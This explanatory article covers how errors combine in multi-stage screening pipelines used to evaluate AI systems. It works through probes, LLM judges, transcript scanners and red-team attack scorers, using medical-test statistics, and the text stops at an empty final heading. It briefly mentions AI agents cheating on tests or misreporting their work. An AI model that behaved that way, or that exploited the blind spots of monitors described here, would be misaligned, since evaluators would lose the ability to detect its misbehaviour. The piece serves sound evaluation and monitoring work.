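# Error propagation in multi-stage screening for AI safety evaluation

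## What a multi-stage screening pipeline is

A multi-stage screening pipeline is a procedure for finding rare things in a large collection. A quick test, called the screen, checks everything and flags part of it, and a slower, more accurate test then examines only the flagged part. A breast cancer programme, for example, X-rays a whole age group and does biopsies only on the women whose images look suspicious. Evaluators of AI systems use the same method because their collections have become too large for people to read. An item is the unit that passes through the pipeline. It may be a prompt, a model's response, a conversation, or a transcript, which is the full record of what an AI agent wrote, the commands it ran and what came back. A case is an item that has the property the evaluators are looking for, such as a harmful answer or an attempt to cheat on a test. Stages form a cascade when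 each receives only what the previous one passed on.

Screening in stages is useful when cases are rare and a reliable verdict takes a lot of work. Both conditions held for Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), who searched transcripts for signs that a test of AI agents was itself broken in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. A run of such a test can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens (word fragments) per task, far more than anyone will read. To measure how many flaws their automated search caught, they wanted about 100 confirmed cases. They estimated that people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many if one transcript in ten had a flaw. By the same calculation, people would have to read 100,000 transcripts if one in a thousand had a flaw.

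A judge is a language model prompted to grade an item. It costs less than a human expert, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every user interaction with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of running the service.

### Three forms of the pipeline

In research, the most common form of multi-stage screening is filtering transcripts before a judge or a person reads them. The evaluators collect the transcripts first and can take their time screening them. They run an inexpensive filter over all of them, such as a keyword search or a cheaper judge, and pass on the transcripts it flags. A judge that searches long agent transcripts in this way is called a scanner. Mohl and colleagues built scanners that graded each transcript from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that changes the test's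 result), and people then checked a sample of the grades.

Companies also filter live traffic before it reaches a stronger classifier. The first screen is often a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a model already running. The model has to compute those activations to answer the user, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the design that Kramár and colleagues describe, the system passes prompts with low probe scores, classifies those with very high scores as harmful, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model for a second check.

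Developers can also use cheap capability tests to decide whether to run an expensive trial. A developer might test a new model on automated question sets about dangerous biology, and run a controlled trial with human participants only if the scores reach a preset threshold. Here an item is a whole model, and a case is a model that actually has the dangerous capability. The developer may screen only a handful of models in a year, so missing one case matters far more than missing one transcript among thousands.

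### Measuring a screen

The vocabulary for a screen's errors comes from diagnostic medicine. Altman and Bland (1994) explained it in *Statistics Notes* with a liver scan given to 344 patients, 258 with diseased livers and 86 without. Prevalence is the share of all items that are cases, here 258 of 344, or 75%. Sensitivity, called recall in computer science, is the share of cases that the test flags, here 231 of 258, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test does not flag, here 54 of 86, or 63%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the test flags, here 32 of 86, or 37%.

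None of this tells a doctor how far to believe an abnormal scan. For that, one starts from the results and works back. Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are cases: 231 of the 263 abnormal scans, or 88%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged items that are non-cases, 54 out of 81, or two-thirds. Both follow from the other measures:

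precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

negative predictive value = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) / (specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence)

Prevalence appears in both formulas, so the same test has a different precision and negative predictive value in populations with different prevalence. Altman and Bland recalculated both values for their liver scan in a hypothetical clinic where only 25% of patients had the disease. Precision fell from 88% to 45%, and negative predictive value rose to 95%. A precision figure from a published study therefore does not apply to a population where cases are rarer.

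The formulas for sensitivity and the false positive rate do not include prevalence, but both rates still depend on the kind of items being screened. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

All of these measures also need a reference label, the verdict treated as true when measuring a stage. For the liver scan, it came from biopsy, surgery or post-mortem examination. For AI transcripts, it usually comes from human experts, which makes it less reliable. Mohl and colleagues report that their graders had reasonable disagreements about what counted as a flaw and may have missed some flaws altogether. Strictly, then, a scanner's measured sensitivity is the share of the items people labeled as cases that the scanner also flagged.

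### A running example

Suppose that evaluators have 100,000 transcripts from an AI agent, and that in 100 of them the agent did something harmful. Prevalence is 0.1%. The evaluators do not know this number, of course; they are trying to find it out. Their screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, which would be a respectable result for an inexpensive classifier. Applied to the whole collection it gives these counts:

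| | Cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Discarded | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 90 out of 5,085, or 1.8%, so a reviewer who opens the flagged transcripts will find about 55 harmless ones for every harmful one. This happens even though the screen is working properly, because harmless transcripts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Flagging a small share of the harmless transcripts therefore produces many more flags than flagging nearly all of the harmful ones.

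The screen is still useful, because it raises the share of cases from one in 1,000 among unscreened transcripts to about one in 57 among flagged ones. The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, measures this improvement. Here it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so a flag multiplies the odds that a transcript is a case by 18, from 1 to 999 to 18 to 999.

The negative predictive value, at 99.99%, is much higher than the precision but warrants more suspicion. A screen that discarded transcripts at random would score 99.9%, because nearly all of the collection is harmless. When harmful transcripts are this rare, a screen can have a high negative predictive value and still lose a large share of them. This screen lost ten, which are now among 94,915 discarded transcripts that won't be checked at any later stage unless someone samples them.

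Results from Mohl and colleagues' scanners show the same effect of prevalence on precision in real data. One scanner model, GPT-5.4, looked for tasks that an agent could pass by guessing and for tools that had broken during the test. Its false positive rates were similar, at 14% for guessing and 11% for broken tools, but its precision was 62% for guessing and only 16% for broken tools. Sensitivity also differed (93% against 74%), but that explains little of the gap in precision. The precision formula implies that about a fifth of the transcripts had a guessing flaw and only about 3% had a broken tool. The confidence intervals are wide because people had checked fewer than 170 transcripts for each flaw, but the intervals for the two precision figures do not overlap.

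### Moving the threshold

Most screens produce a score, and evaluators flag items that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. *The sensitivity and specificity of tests*, an explainer for clinicians, uses the example of diagnosing diabetes from blood sugar. With a threshold of 5 mmol/L, the test finds 98% of diabetics, but its specificity is below 25%, so it labels most healthy people as diabetic. With a threshold above 13 mmol/L, it labels no healthy people as diabetic but misses many diabetics.

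For the running example, assume that the screen's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for cases and one for non-cases, and that the distance between them is what produces the 90% and 5% above. Three positions of the threshold then give:

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Cases flagged | Cases missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 73 | 27 | 999 | 6.8% |
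| 5% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 20% | 98% | 98 | 2 | 19,980 | 0.5% |

As the threshold loosens, each additional case found comes with many more false alarms. Moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one finds 17 more cases, with about 235 extra false alarms per case. Moving from the middle to the loosest finds another 8, with nearly 1,900 per case. Only a better screen, with its two curves further apart, can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time.

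Where to stop depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates. They gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless prompts, which makes sense for a service where a false alarm can obstruct a legitimate user. Mohl and colleagues sent flagged transcripts to a person who could dismiss false alarms, and focused on reducing misses.

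### When a search finds nothing

Evaluators often examine a batch of items and find no failures. They can then use the rule of three to bound the failure rate. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications so far from an operation, and described it as valid for n above 30. They credit it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

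If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Suppose the evaluators in the running example had skipped the screen and read 1,000 transcripts at random. They would expect to find one harmful transcript, and would have a 37% chance of finding none. If they found none, they could correctly claim, by the rule, with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, but the collection could still contain about 300 harmful transcripts.

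The rule also assumes that the reader recognises a failure on seeing one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on medical evidence, warns that "zero events detected" does not show an absence of harm, and treats a thorough search as more important than the formula. If the sensitivity has been measured, it is easy to correct the bound to 3/(n × sensitivity), because each item yields a detected failure with probability sensitivity × p. Mohl and colleagues' planned sample sizes follow this pattern. Ruling out a flaw rate of 5% when no flaws are found takes 59 transcripts if the reader misses nothing, about 75 if the reader catches 80% of flaws, and about 120 if a scanner catches half. This assumes that people check every flag and remove all false alarms.

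### Power, cost and validity

Power is the probability that an evaluation detects a problem of a stated size if the problem exists. The screen limits power because no later stage can recover a case that the screen has discarded. If a model misbehaves in only one of the 100,000 transcripts, the pipeline in the running example has at most a 90% chance of detecting the misbehavior. If the model misbehaves in five, the chance that the screen flags at least one is above 99.99%, provided that its misses are independent. They may well not be, because the screen could miss all five if they are versions of one unfamiliar trick.

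The total work in a pipeline consists of screening every transcript and examining the ones the screen flags. At ten minutes per transcript, an expert would need about 16,700 hours to read the whole collection and about 850 to read the flagged part. About 830 of those 850 hours would be spent on harmless transcripts. If the screen takes little work to run, the total therefore depends mostly on its false positive rate.

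Validity is whether the pipeline's result supports the claim people draw from it. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, the running example ends with 90 confirmed cases, so a reported rate of 0.09% understates the true rate by a tenth. Comparisons between models can be further off. If a second model also misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 transcripts, but in a way the screen catches only 60% of the time, it will appear a third safer than the first.

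## How errors combine across stages

### When every stage must flag an item

Suppose the evaluators in the running example add a second stage. A judge reads the 5,085 transcripts that the screen flagged, and only those that the judge also flags go to a person. On its own, the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%.

A harmful transcript reaches the person only if the screen flags it and the judge then flags it too, so the two chances multiply. The same goes for harmless transcripts:

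overall sensitivity = sensitivity of stage 1 × sensitivity of stage 2 among the cases that stage 1 flagged

overall false positive rate = false positive rate of stage 1 × false positive rate of stage 2 among the non-cases that stage 1 flagged

Evaluators seldom know the second factor in either rule, because they usually test a judge on its own set of examples and not on the transcripts that a particular screen passes to it. The usual solution is to assume that the stages err independently. Under that assumption, the judge is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless transcript that the screen wrongly flagged than any other harmless transcript, so evaluators can use the rates from the judge's own test set in the formulas. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics,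 and because manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on one another.

With independent errors, the overall sensitivity in the running example is 90% × 95%, or 85.5%, and the overall false positive rate is 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. On average, that gives:

| | Cases | Non-cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the screen | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
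| Flagged by screen and judge | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
| Flagged by the judge alone, reading everything | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

The reviewer now reads about 185 transcripts instead of 5,085. At ten minutes each, that takes about 31 hours instead of 850. Nearly half of the 185 are harmful.

The drawback is more missed cases. The second factor in the sensitivity formula is a proportion and cannot exceed 1, so no later stage can raise the overall sensitivity above the first stage's 90%. Missed cases also accumulate as stages are added. Five independent stages, each with a sensitivity of 90%, would together find only 59% of cases.

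### Likelihood ratios multiply

The same arithmetic is easier to do in odds. Each stage multiplies the odds that an item is a case by its likelihood ratio:

final odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio of stage 1 × likelihood ratio of stage 2

The screen's likelihood ratio is 18, and the judge's is 95% divided by 2%, or 47.5. The odds that a transcript is harmful start at 1 to 999, and flags from both stages raise them to 855 to 999, which gives the 46% precision in the table. If harmful transcripts were ten times rarer, the same two stages would reach a precision of about 8%, and getting to 50% would require a third stage with a likelihood ratio of about 12.

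*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The team's automated scorer had reported many successful attacks, but most turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful request. The paper models such a scorer with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, and assumes that 5% of attacks succeed. Out of 1,000 attacks, the scorer flags 330, of which 45 are real successes, so precision is 14%. Adding an independent judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 10% raises precision to 57%, but the judge also rejects about seven of the 45 real successes. All of these rates are illustrative rather than measured, and the team's own platform still uses a simple heuristic scorer where the judge is meant to go.

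### Cost and the first threshold

The cost of a two-stage cascade is:

cost = number of items × (cost of stage 1 per item + share of items flagged × cost of stage 2 per item)

If the screen costs $0.001 per transcript and the judge $0.10, screening the collection costs $100 and judging the flagged transcripts costs about $509, for a total of about $609. Having the judge read every transcript would cost $10,000 and find 9.5 more cases, at an extra cost of nearly $1,000 per case. That may be worth paying if a single missed case could change a decision to release a model.

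If the two stages' errors are independent, swapping the stages would not change the share of cases or non-cases that get two flags, but the judge would again have to read all 100,000 transcripts. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) examines the same trade-off for COVID-19, using a rapid test followed by a laboratory test for anyone who tested positive. In a simulated population of 100,000 with 50 infections, the cascade needed 3,034 laboratory tests instead of 100,000, but found 32 of the infections, against 45 for the laboratory test alone. Cascades save the most second-stage tests when cases are rare, because true positives also need a second test. With 20,000 infections, the cascade needed 16,400 laboratory tests.

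Evaluators with a fixed budget can work backwards from it to the screen's threshold. They subtract the cost of screening, divide what is left by the price of a second-stage check, and send that many of the highest-scoring items on. When cases are rare, nearly all flagged items are false alarms, so the affordable share of flagged items is close to the false positive rate that the screen can be allowed. For the running example, with the same two bell curves for the screen's scores as before, the options look like this:

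| Screen's false positive rate | Items sent to the judge | Total cost | Cases with both flags | False alarms with both flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,072 | $207 | 69 | 20 | 78% |
| 5% | 5,085 | $609 | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
| 20% | 20,078 | $2,108 | 93 | 400 | 19% |
| No screen | 100,000 | $10,000 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |

Going from the first row to the second costs about $24 for each extra case, and going from the second to the third costs about $190. Removing the screen costs about $4,500 for each case beyond that. An evaluator who could afford $2,000 would do well to spend it on a looser threshold. However, the looser threshold roughly triples the number of transcripts for the final reader, who also has a limited budget.

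When the judge can read only a fixed number of transcripts, the pipeline misses a larger share of cases as the collection grows, even if the screen and the judge stay the same. For example, if the collection doubles to 200,000 transcripts and the judge can still read only 5,085, the threshold has to rise, which lowers the screen's sensitivity from 90% to about 83%.

Both stages usually have adjustable thresholds, and a loose screen with a strict judge may do better than the reverse. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes searching over combinations of thresholds for one that meets a target for the whole sequence. This requires knowing how the second test performs on items that passed the first, which evaluators seldom know.

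### Flagging an item if any stage does

A pipeline can also count an item as flagged if either stage flags it. Now a case is missed only if both stages miss it. With independent errors:

overall sensitivity = 1 − (1 − sensitivity of stage 1) × (1 − sensitivity of stage 2)

overall false positive rate = 1 − (1 − false positive rate of stage 1) × (1 − false positive rate of stage 2)

In the running example, sensitivity rises to 99.5%, so the pipeline misses one harmful transcript in 200. The false positive rate rises to 6.9%, giving about 6,900 false alarms and a precision of 1.4%. The rule also saves very little money, with a cost of about $9,590, because the judge has to read everything the screen did not flag. The rule suits pairs of cheap stages, such as two probes or two keyword lists placed in front of a judge.

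Doctors sometimes use a compromise that Fanshawe and colleagues call "believe the extreme". They accept clear results from the first test and run the second only on patients whose first result was indeterminate. Kramár and colleagues' design for Gemini works the same way, with a language model checking only the prompts that score between a probe's two thresholds. The language model can remove false alarms from that group, but harmful prompts that score below the lower threshold never reach it, so that threshold limits the design's sensitivity.

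### When stages make the same mistakes

Independence is often a poor assumption. A refusal that quotes a harmful request can fool a keyword filter, and it can fool a language model for much the same reason. To allow for this, statisticians add a covariance to each product, which is the amount by which the chance of two flags exceeds what independence predicts. Cases and non-cases each have their own:

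overall sensitivity = sensitivity of stage 1 × sensitivity of stage 2 + covariance among cases

overall false positive rate = false positive rate of stage 1 × false positive rate of stage 2 + covariance among non-cases

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infection in sheep, uses these formulas for tests in series. The covariances have upper limits because the share of items that both stages flag cannot exceed the share that the stricter stage flags. In the running example, the overall sensitivity can therefore be at most 90% and the overall false positive rate at most 2%.

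Positive dependence therefore has one good effect and one bad one. If the cases that the judge would miss are mostly cases that the screen has already missed, the judge loses few of those it receives, and the overall sensitivity ends up above the simple product. If the harmless transcripts that fool the screen also tend to fool the judge, the judge removes few of them. The next table gives both effects for several levels of correlation, which is covariance rescaled so that 0 means independence:

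| Correlation between the stages' flags | Cases with both flags | False alarms with both flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 86 | 405 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 87 | 710 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 88 | 1,319 | 6% |
| Highest possible (0.69 for cases, 0.62 for non-cases) | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |

A correlation of only 0.1 quadruples the false alarms but barely changes the number of cases found. If errors were independent, both stages would flag just one harmless transcript in a thousand, so even a slight tendency to share mistakes has a large effect by comparison. At the highest possible correlation, the screen has already flagged every harmless transcript that the judge flags. Precision is then no better than if the judge had read the whole collection alone, and the screen's only benefit is to save money.

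Evaluators who know each stage's rates but not how the stages depend on each other can predict sensitivity fairly well but precision hardly at all. Precision is easier to check afterwards, because people read the transcripts that remain after the last stage and can count the false alarms. Measuring the judge on transcripts that the screen has flagged, instead of on a general test set, gives the correct rate to multiply by the screen's rate. Fanshawe and colleagues ask researchers to publish tables of both tests' results against the true diagnosis, so that others can calculate the dependence between the tests.

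In the Oxford FIT study, patients with symptoms took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 were positive on the first test and 111 on the second. If the errors were independent, about 11 people would have had two false positives, but 63 did. As a result, only 8 of the 71 patients with two positive results had cancer, or 11%, compared with the roughly 40% expected under independence. Eight of the ten patients with cancer were positive both times, slightly more than the seven expected under independence, but ten patients are too few to draw strong conclusions about sensitivity.

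Under the rule that flags an item if either stage does, positive dependence has the opposite effects. The second stage catches fewer of the cases the first missed, and adds fewer false alarms, than it would if the stages were independent. Fanshawe and colleagues calculated that repeating the stool test would raise sensitivity from 90% to 99% if the errors were independent. In the data it stayed at 90%, because the one patient with cancer who tested negative the first time tested negative again.

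### How far AI judges share mistakes

Noumi and colleagues model dependence as a number from 0 to 1, which is how often the judge copies the first scorer's verdict on responses that the scorer got wrong. They write that when this number reaches 1, the judge's likelihood ratio falls to exactly 1 and the second stage adds nothing. This is true if the judge copies every flag it receives. Under their definition, however, the judge copies only the wrong flags, so it accepts every false alarm while still rejecting 15% of the real successes. The ratio then falls to 0.85, and precision is slightly lower than with no judge. The two readings give similar results at intermediate values. When the judge copies 60% of the time, precision drops from 57% to between 17% and 19%. These figures are calculated from assumed rates, and neither the figures nor the rates have been measured.

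Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often two inexpensive classifiers and three language-model judges made the same mistakes on answers, essays and dialogues that people had already graded. On the first classifier's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if errors were independent. For the second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of this overlap may come from the reference labels. On most of the panels with graded scales, the first classifier and all three language models gave lower marks than the human raters, which could reflect unwritten conventions among the raters more than mistakes by the models. None of the tasks involved searching for rare harmful behaviour. However, many safety pipelines also pair a small classifier with a larger language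 model, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that combining the two in a cascade mainly saved money and did little for accuracy.

Studies of voting panels also suggest that correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine provided about as much evidence as two independent votes. If errors in the running example had a correlation of about 0.2, precision would be about 11% instead of 46%. The correlation might not be exactly the same there, because Hossain and colleagues' figure mixes both kinds of error.

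The obvious remedy is to make the second stage different from the first. Noumi and colleagues recommend using a model from another provider, different evidence, or a rule-based check on something the first model cannot fake. Changing the provider is probably the weakest of these. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, but also when they are individually accurate. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different providers. A check on different evidence is more likely to fail on different cases. For example, after a judge reads an agent's account of its work, a program could compare the files from before and after the run.

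### The chance of catching at least one case

Sometimes evaluators only need to know whether a model ever does a certain thing, and one confirmed example is enough. Each item they put through the pipeline yields a detected case with a probability of prevalence × overall sensitivity. By the same logic as the rule of three, a 95% chance of at least one detection takes:

number of items ≈ 3 / (prevalence × overall sensitivity)

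At a prevalence of 0.1%, the cascade, with an overall sensitivity of 85.5%, needs about 3,500 transcripts. The judge alone, with a sensitivity of 95%, would need about 3,200 for the same power. The cascade needs 11% more transcripts, but processing them costs about $21 instead of $316.

This comparison leaves out the cost of producing the transcripts. If each one costs more than about $0.84 to generate, running the judge on every transcript is cheaper than using the cascade, which needs 350 more transcripts. Screening is therefore most useful when the transcripts already exist, as in a company's logs, and less useful when evaluators must run an agent for hours to get each one.

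The formula also assumes that a person checks the flags. Among 3,500 transcripts, the cascade would flag about three harmful ones and between three and four harmless ones, so a flag alone does not show that a transcript is harmful. The formula further assumes that the screen's misses are independent. If there is a 10% chance the screen cannot detect the way this model misbehaves, power cannot exceed 90%, however many transcripts the evaluators collect.

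### Items lost between stages

So far we have assumed that every flagged item reaches the second stage. In practice some do not, and newborn hearing screening has unusually good records of how many. Hospitals test babies in the first days of life and retest those who fail. *Quality measures of two-stage newborn hearing screening* (Manz, Nennstiel et al., 2025) reviewed 85 such programmes with 1,125,617 babies. One common method measures faint sounds that a healthy inner ear gives off. In programmes that used it for both tests, a median of 14% of the babies who failed the first test never had the second. In one of the 85 programmes, the figure was 72%.

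Manz and colleagues count the lost babies as needing a specialist, along with those who fail twice. When few babies are deaf, this gives:

share referred = share failing the first test × (share lost + (1 − share lost) × false positive rate of the second test)

If 10% of babies fail the first test, 14% of those miss the second test, and the second test wrongly fails 20% of the rest, then 3.1% of all babies need a referral, nearly half of them because they missed an appointment. Germany's target is a maximum of 4%, and poor follow-up alone can bring a programme close to that limit.

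The review also has a result that seems to weaken the case for using different methods at each stage. Programmes that repeated the same test referred fewer babies (1.3% and 2.7%, depending on the test) than programmes that switched methods (3.9% and 5.9%). Manz and colleagues suspect this is because staff had less practice with the second method. False alarms in newborns also often come from fluid in the ear canal or a noisy room, which may be gone by the second test, whereas a judge that rereads a transcript gets exactly the same text. A low referral rate also doesn't show that a programme finds the deaf babies, and the review could not compare sensitivity because most studies did not report what happened to the referred babies.

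AI pipelines lose items when a transcript is too long for the judge, a provider's filter blocks the request, or the judge returns no usable verdict. The effect depends on how the software handles these items. If the judge in the running example fails on 14% of flagged transcripts and the software treats those as harmless, the number of cases flagged at both stages drops from 85.5 to about 74. If the software sends them to a person instead, as the hearing programmes do, about 86 cases remain, but the number of transcripts to review by hand grows from 185 to about 870.

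Noumi and colleagues found the first of these practices in PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming tool, which recorded an attempt as a failed attack when it could not score it. They argue that such losses are unlikely to be random, because a provider is more likely to block a response when the attack has worked. Manz and colleagues' formula, by contrast, assumes that babies drop out regardless of their hearing. If the judge failed to score 30% of the harmful transcripts it received and the software counted them as harmless, only 60 of the 100 cases would be left, even though the judge's measured sensitivity would still be 95%. Noumi and colleagues recommend recording "unscoreable" as a separate verdict and reporting how many items received it.

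## Estimating a failure rate when discarded items go unchecked

Evaluators usually want to know how often a model misbehaves, but a pipeline gives them only a list of confirmed cases. In the running example, the screen has a sensitivity of 90%, so the 90 confirmed cases understate the true rate by only a tenth, but the evaluators don't know the sensitivity. If they calculate it from the transcripts that experts labeled, they will get 100%, because the experts saw only transcripts the screen had flagged.

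### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a patient's result on the test under study affects whether the patient goes on to the definitive test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Most of those with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but few of the others do:

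| Scan | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and its specificity was 58%. But three-quarters of people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of people with normal scans, so missed cancers are underrepresented among the biopsied. The last column corrects for this by applying the biopsy findings from each scan group to everyone in that group. This gives a sensitivity of 67 out of 117, or 57%, and a specificity of 91%. The uncorrected figures therefore overstate both the share of cancers the scan catches and how often it raises false alarms.

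A prevalence estimate can be too low or too high. The 55 confirmed cancers are 11% of the 500 people and 48% of the 115 who had a biopsy, while the corrected estimate is 23%. A pipeline that divides its confirmed cases by the size of the whole collection reports a rate that is too low, like the 11% figure.

The correction in the last column comes from a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. For a screen, it is:

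sensitivity = (flagged items × precision) / (flagged items × precision + discarded items × miss share)

Here the miss share is the proportion of discarded items that are cases. Both it and the precision are estimated from the items that people checked. In a breast cancer study, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the correction lowered the estimated sensitivity of a needle test from 97% to 86%. Researchers have often overlooked this problem, which is called verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

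### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes that the checked items in each group are typical of the unchecked ones, which statisticians call missing at random. This holds if the decision to check an item depends only on information the evaluators have recorded, such as the screen's result, and not on whether the item is really a case. It would fail if reviewers opened discarded transcripts mainly when a user had complained, because those transcripts would contain more cases than the rest, and the correction would overstate the screen's misses. If reviewers preferred short transcripts, and harmful behaviour was more common in long ones, the correction would understate the misses. Evaluators can avoid both problems by randomly selecting which discarded items to check.

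The prostate cancer data in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) show how much an estimate can depend on this assumption. The 403 men each had three screening tests, and a biopsy was recommended if any test was positive. All three tests were negative for 221 men, and only one of them had a biopsy, because software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The Begg and Greenes formula applies his result to the other 220, so it adds either no missed cancers or 220. The corrected sensitivities were close to the uncorrected ones, so his biopsy was evidently negative. Day and colleagues note that the assumption fails by design when nobody with a negative screen has the definitive test, and they repeat the standard advice to check a random share of such people.

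Even with random checking, the estimated sensitivity is unstable when checkers find only a few misses. In Cronin and Vickers' example, five cancers among the 40 biopsied people with normal scans give a sensitivity of 57%. Two would give 77%, one 87%, and none 100%. They found the same problem in a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

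### Why a hard cut-off leaves the rate unknown

Many pipelines use a hard cut-off, so that everything above the threshold goes to a reviewer and nothing below it does. The number of cases in the collection is:

cases = flagged items × precision + discarded items × miss share

In the running example, the experts' labels establish that the first part is 90. The data contain no information about the miss share, because the evaluators would have the same records whether the screen had discarded no cases, ten, or 94,915. Without further assumptions, the rate could be anywhere from 0.09% to 95%. Statisticians call such a rate "not identified". A larger collection would not help, because its discarded items would also go unchecked.

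To estimate the failure rate, evaluators must give every discarded item some chance of being checked, though the chance can differ between items. In a simulation by Cronin and Vickers, it ranged from 0.6% for the tenth of people with the lowest test scores to 34% for the tenth with the highest. Evaluators then weight each checked item by one divided by its chance of being checked, so an item with a 1% chance stands for 100 items. This weighting cannot account for items that had no chance of being checked.

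Evaluators sometimes calculate the failure rate using the screen's sensitivity on another dataset. This assumes that the screen misses the same share of failures in both datasets.

### Two-phase sampling

In two-phase sampling, also called double sampling, evaluators screen every item and then label random samples of both the flagged and the discarded items. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the theory in 1938. As Evans, Guttman and colleagues recount, Bross showed in 1954 that correcting an observed proportion requires both the false positive and the false negative rate, and Tenenbein proposed in the early 1970s to get them by double sampling. The estimate weights each group by its size:

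estimated rate = share flagged × precision + share discarded × miss share

Its variance, apart from a small term for the first phase, is:

variance = (share flagged)² × precision × (1 − precision) / labels on flagged items + (share discarded)² × miss share × (1 − miss share) / labels on discarded items

The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. To make it as small as possible, evaluators should divide their labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation, which is √(share of cases × (1 − share of cases)). Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. For 2,000 labels in the running example, different splits give:

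| Labels on flagged items | Labels on discarded items | Standard error, in cases |
|---|---|---|
| 102 (same proportions as the collection) | 1,898 | 70 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 53 |
| 815 (Neyman allocation) | 1,185 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| 1,800 | 200 | 71 |

Labeling 2,000 transcripts at random, with no screen, would give a standard error of 71 cases. Two-phase sampling with a good split halves that error, and random labeling would need nearly four times as many labels to match it. An even split does almost as well as the best one, so evaluators don't need to calculate the best split precisely. They couldn't do so anyway, because the formula uses the precision and the miss share that they are trying to measure. They can estimate both from a small pilot sample, but if the pilot contains no misses, the formula will allot no labels to the discarded items. A sensible plan sets a minimum number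 of labels for that group.

Two-phase sampling does not always give the most precise estimate for the money. Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation*, compared it with giving the accurate test to everyone in a smaller sample. The smaller sample was more precise for the same money in several settings where the cheap test had a sensitivity and specificity of only 80%, the accurate test cost just five times as much, and at least 10% of people had the disease. Most AI screens differ on the last two points, because experts cost far more than a classifier and cases are rare.

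Bekmetjev and colleagues were mainly interested in an alternative that needs no accurate test. It runs the cheap test twice on some or all of the sample and estimates the error rates from how often the two results disagree. It often cost less than two-phase sampling, but it assumes that the two runs err independently, which is unlikely when the same language model reads the same transcript twice. It also did badly in some simulations where cases were rare. In the worst one, the true prevalence was 0.1% and the average estimate was 3.0%.

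### How little a small audit can show

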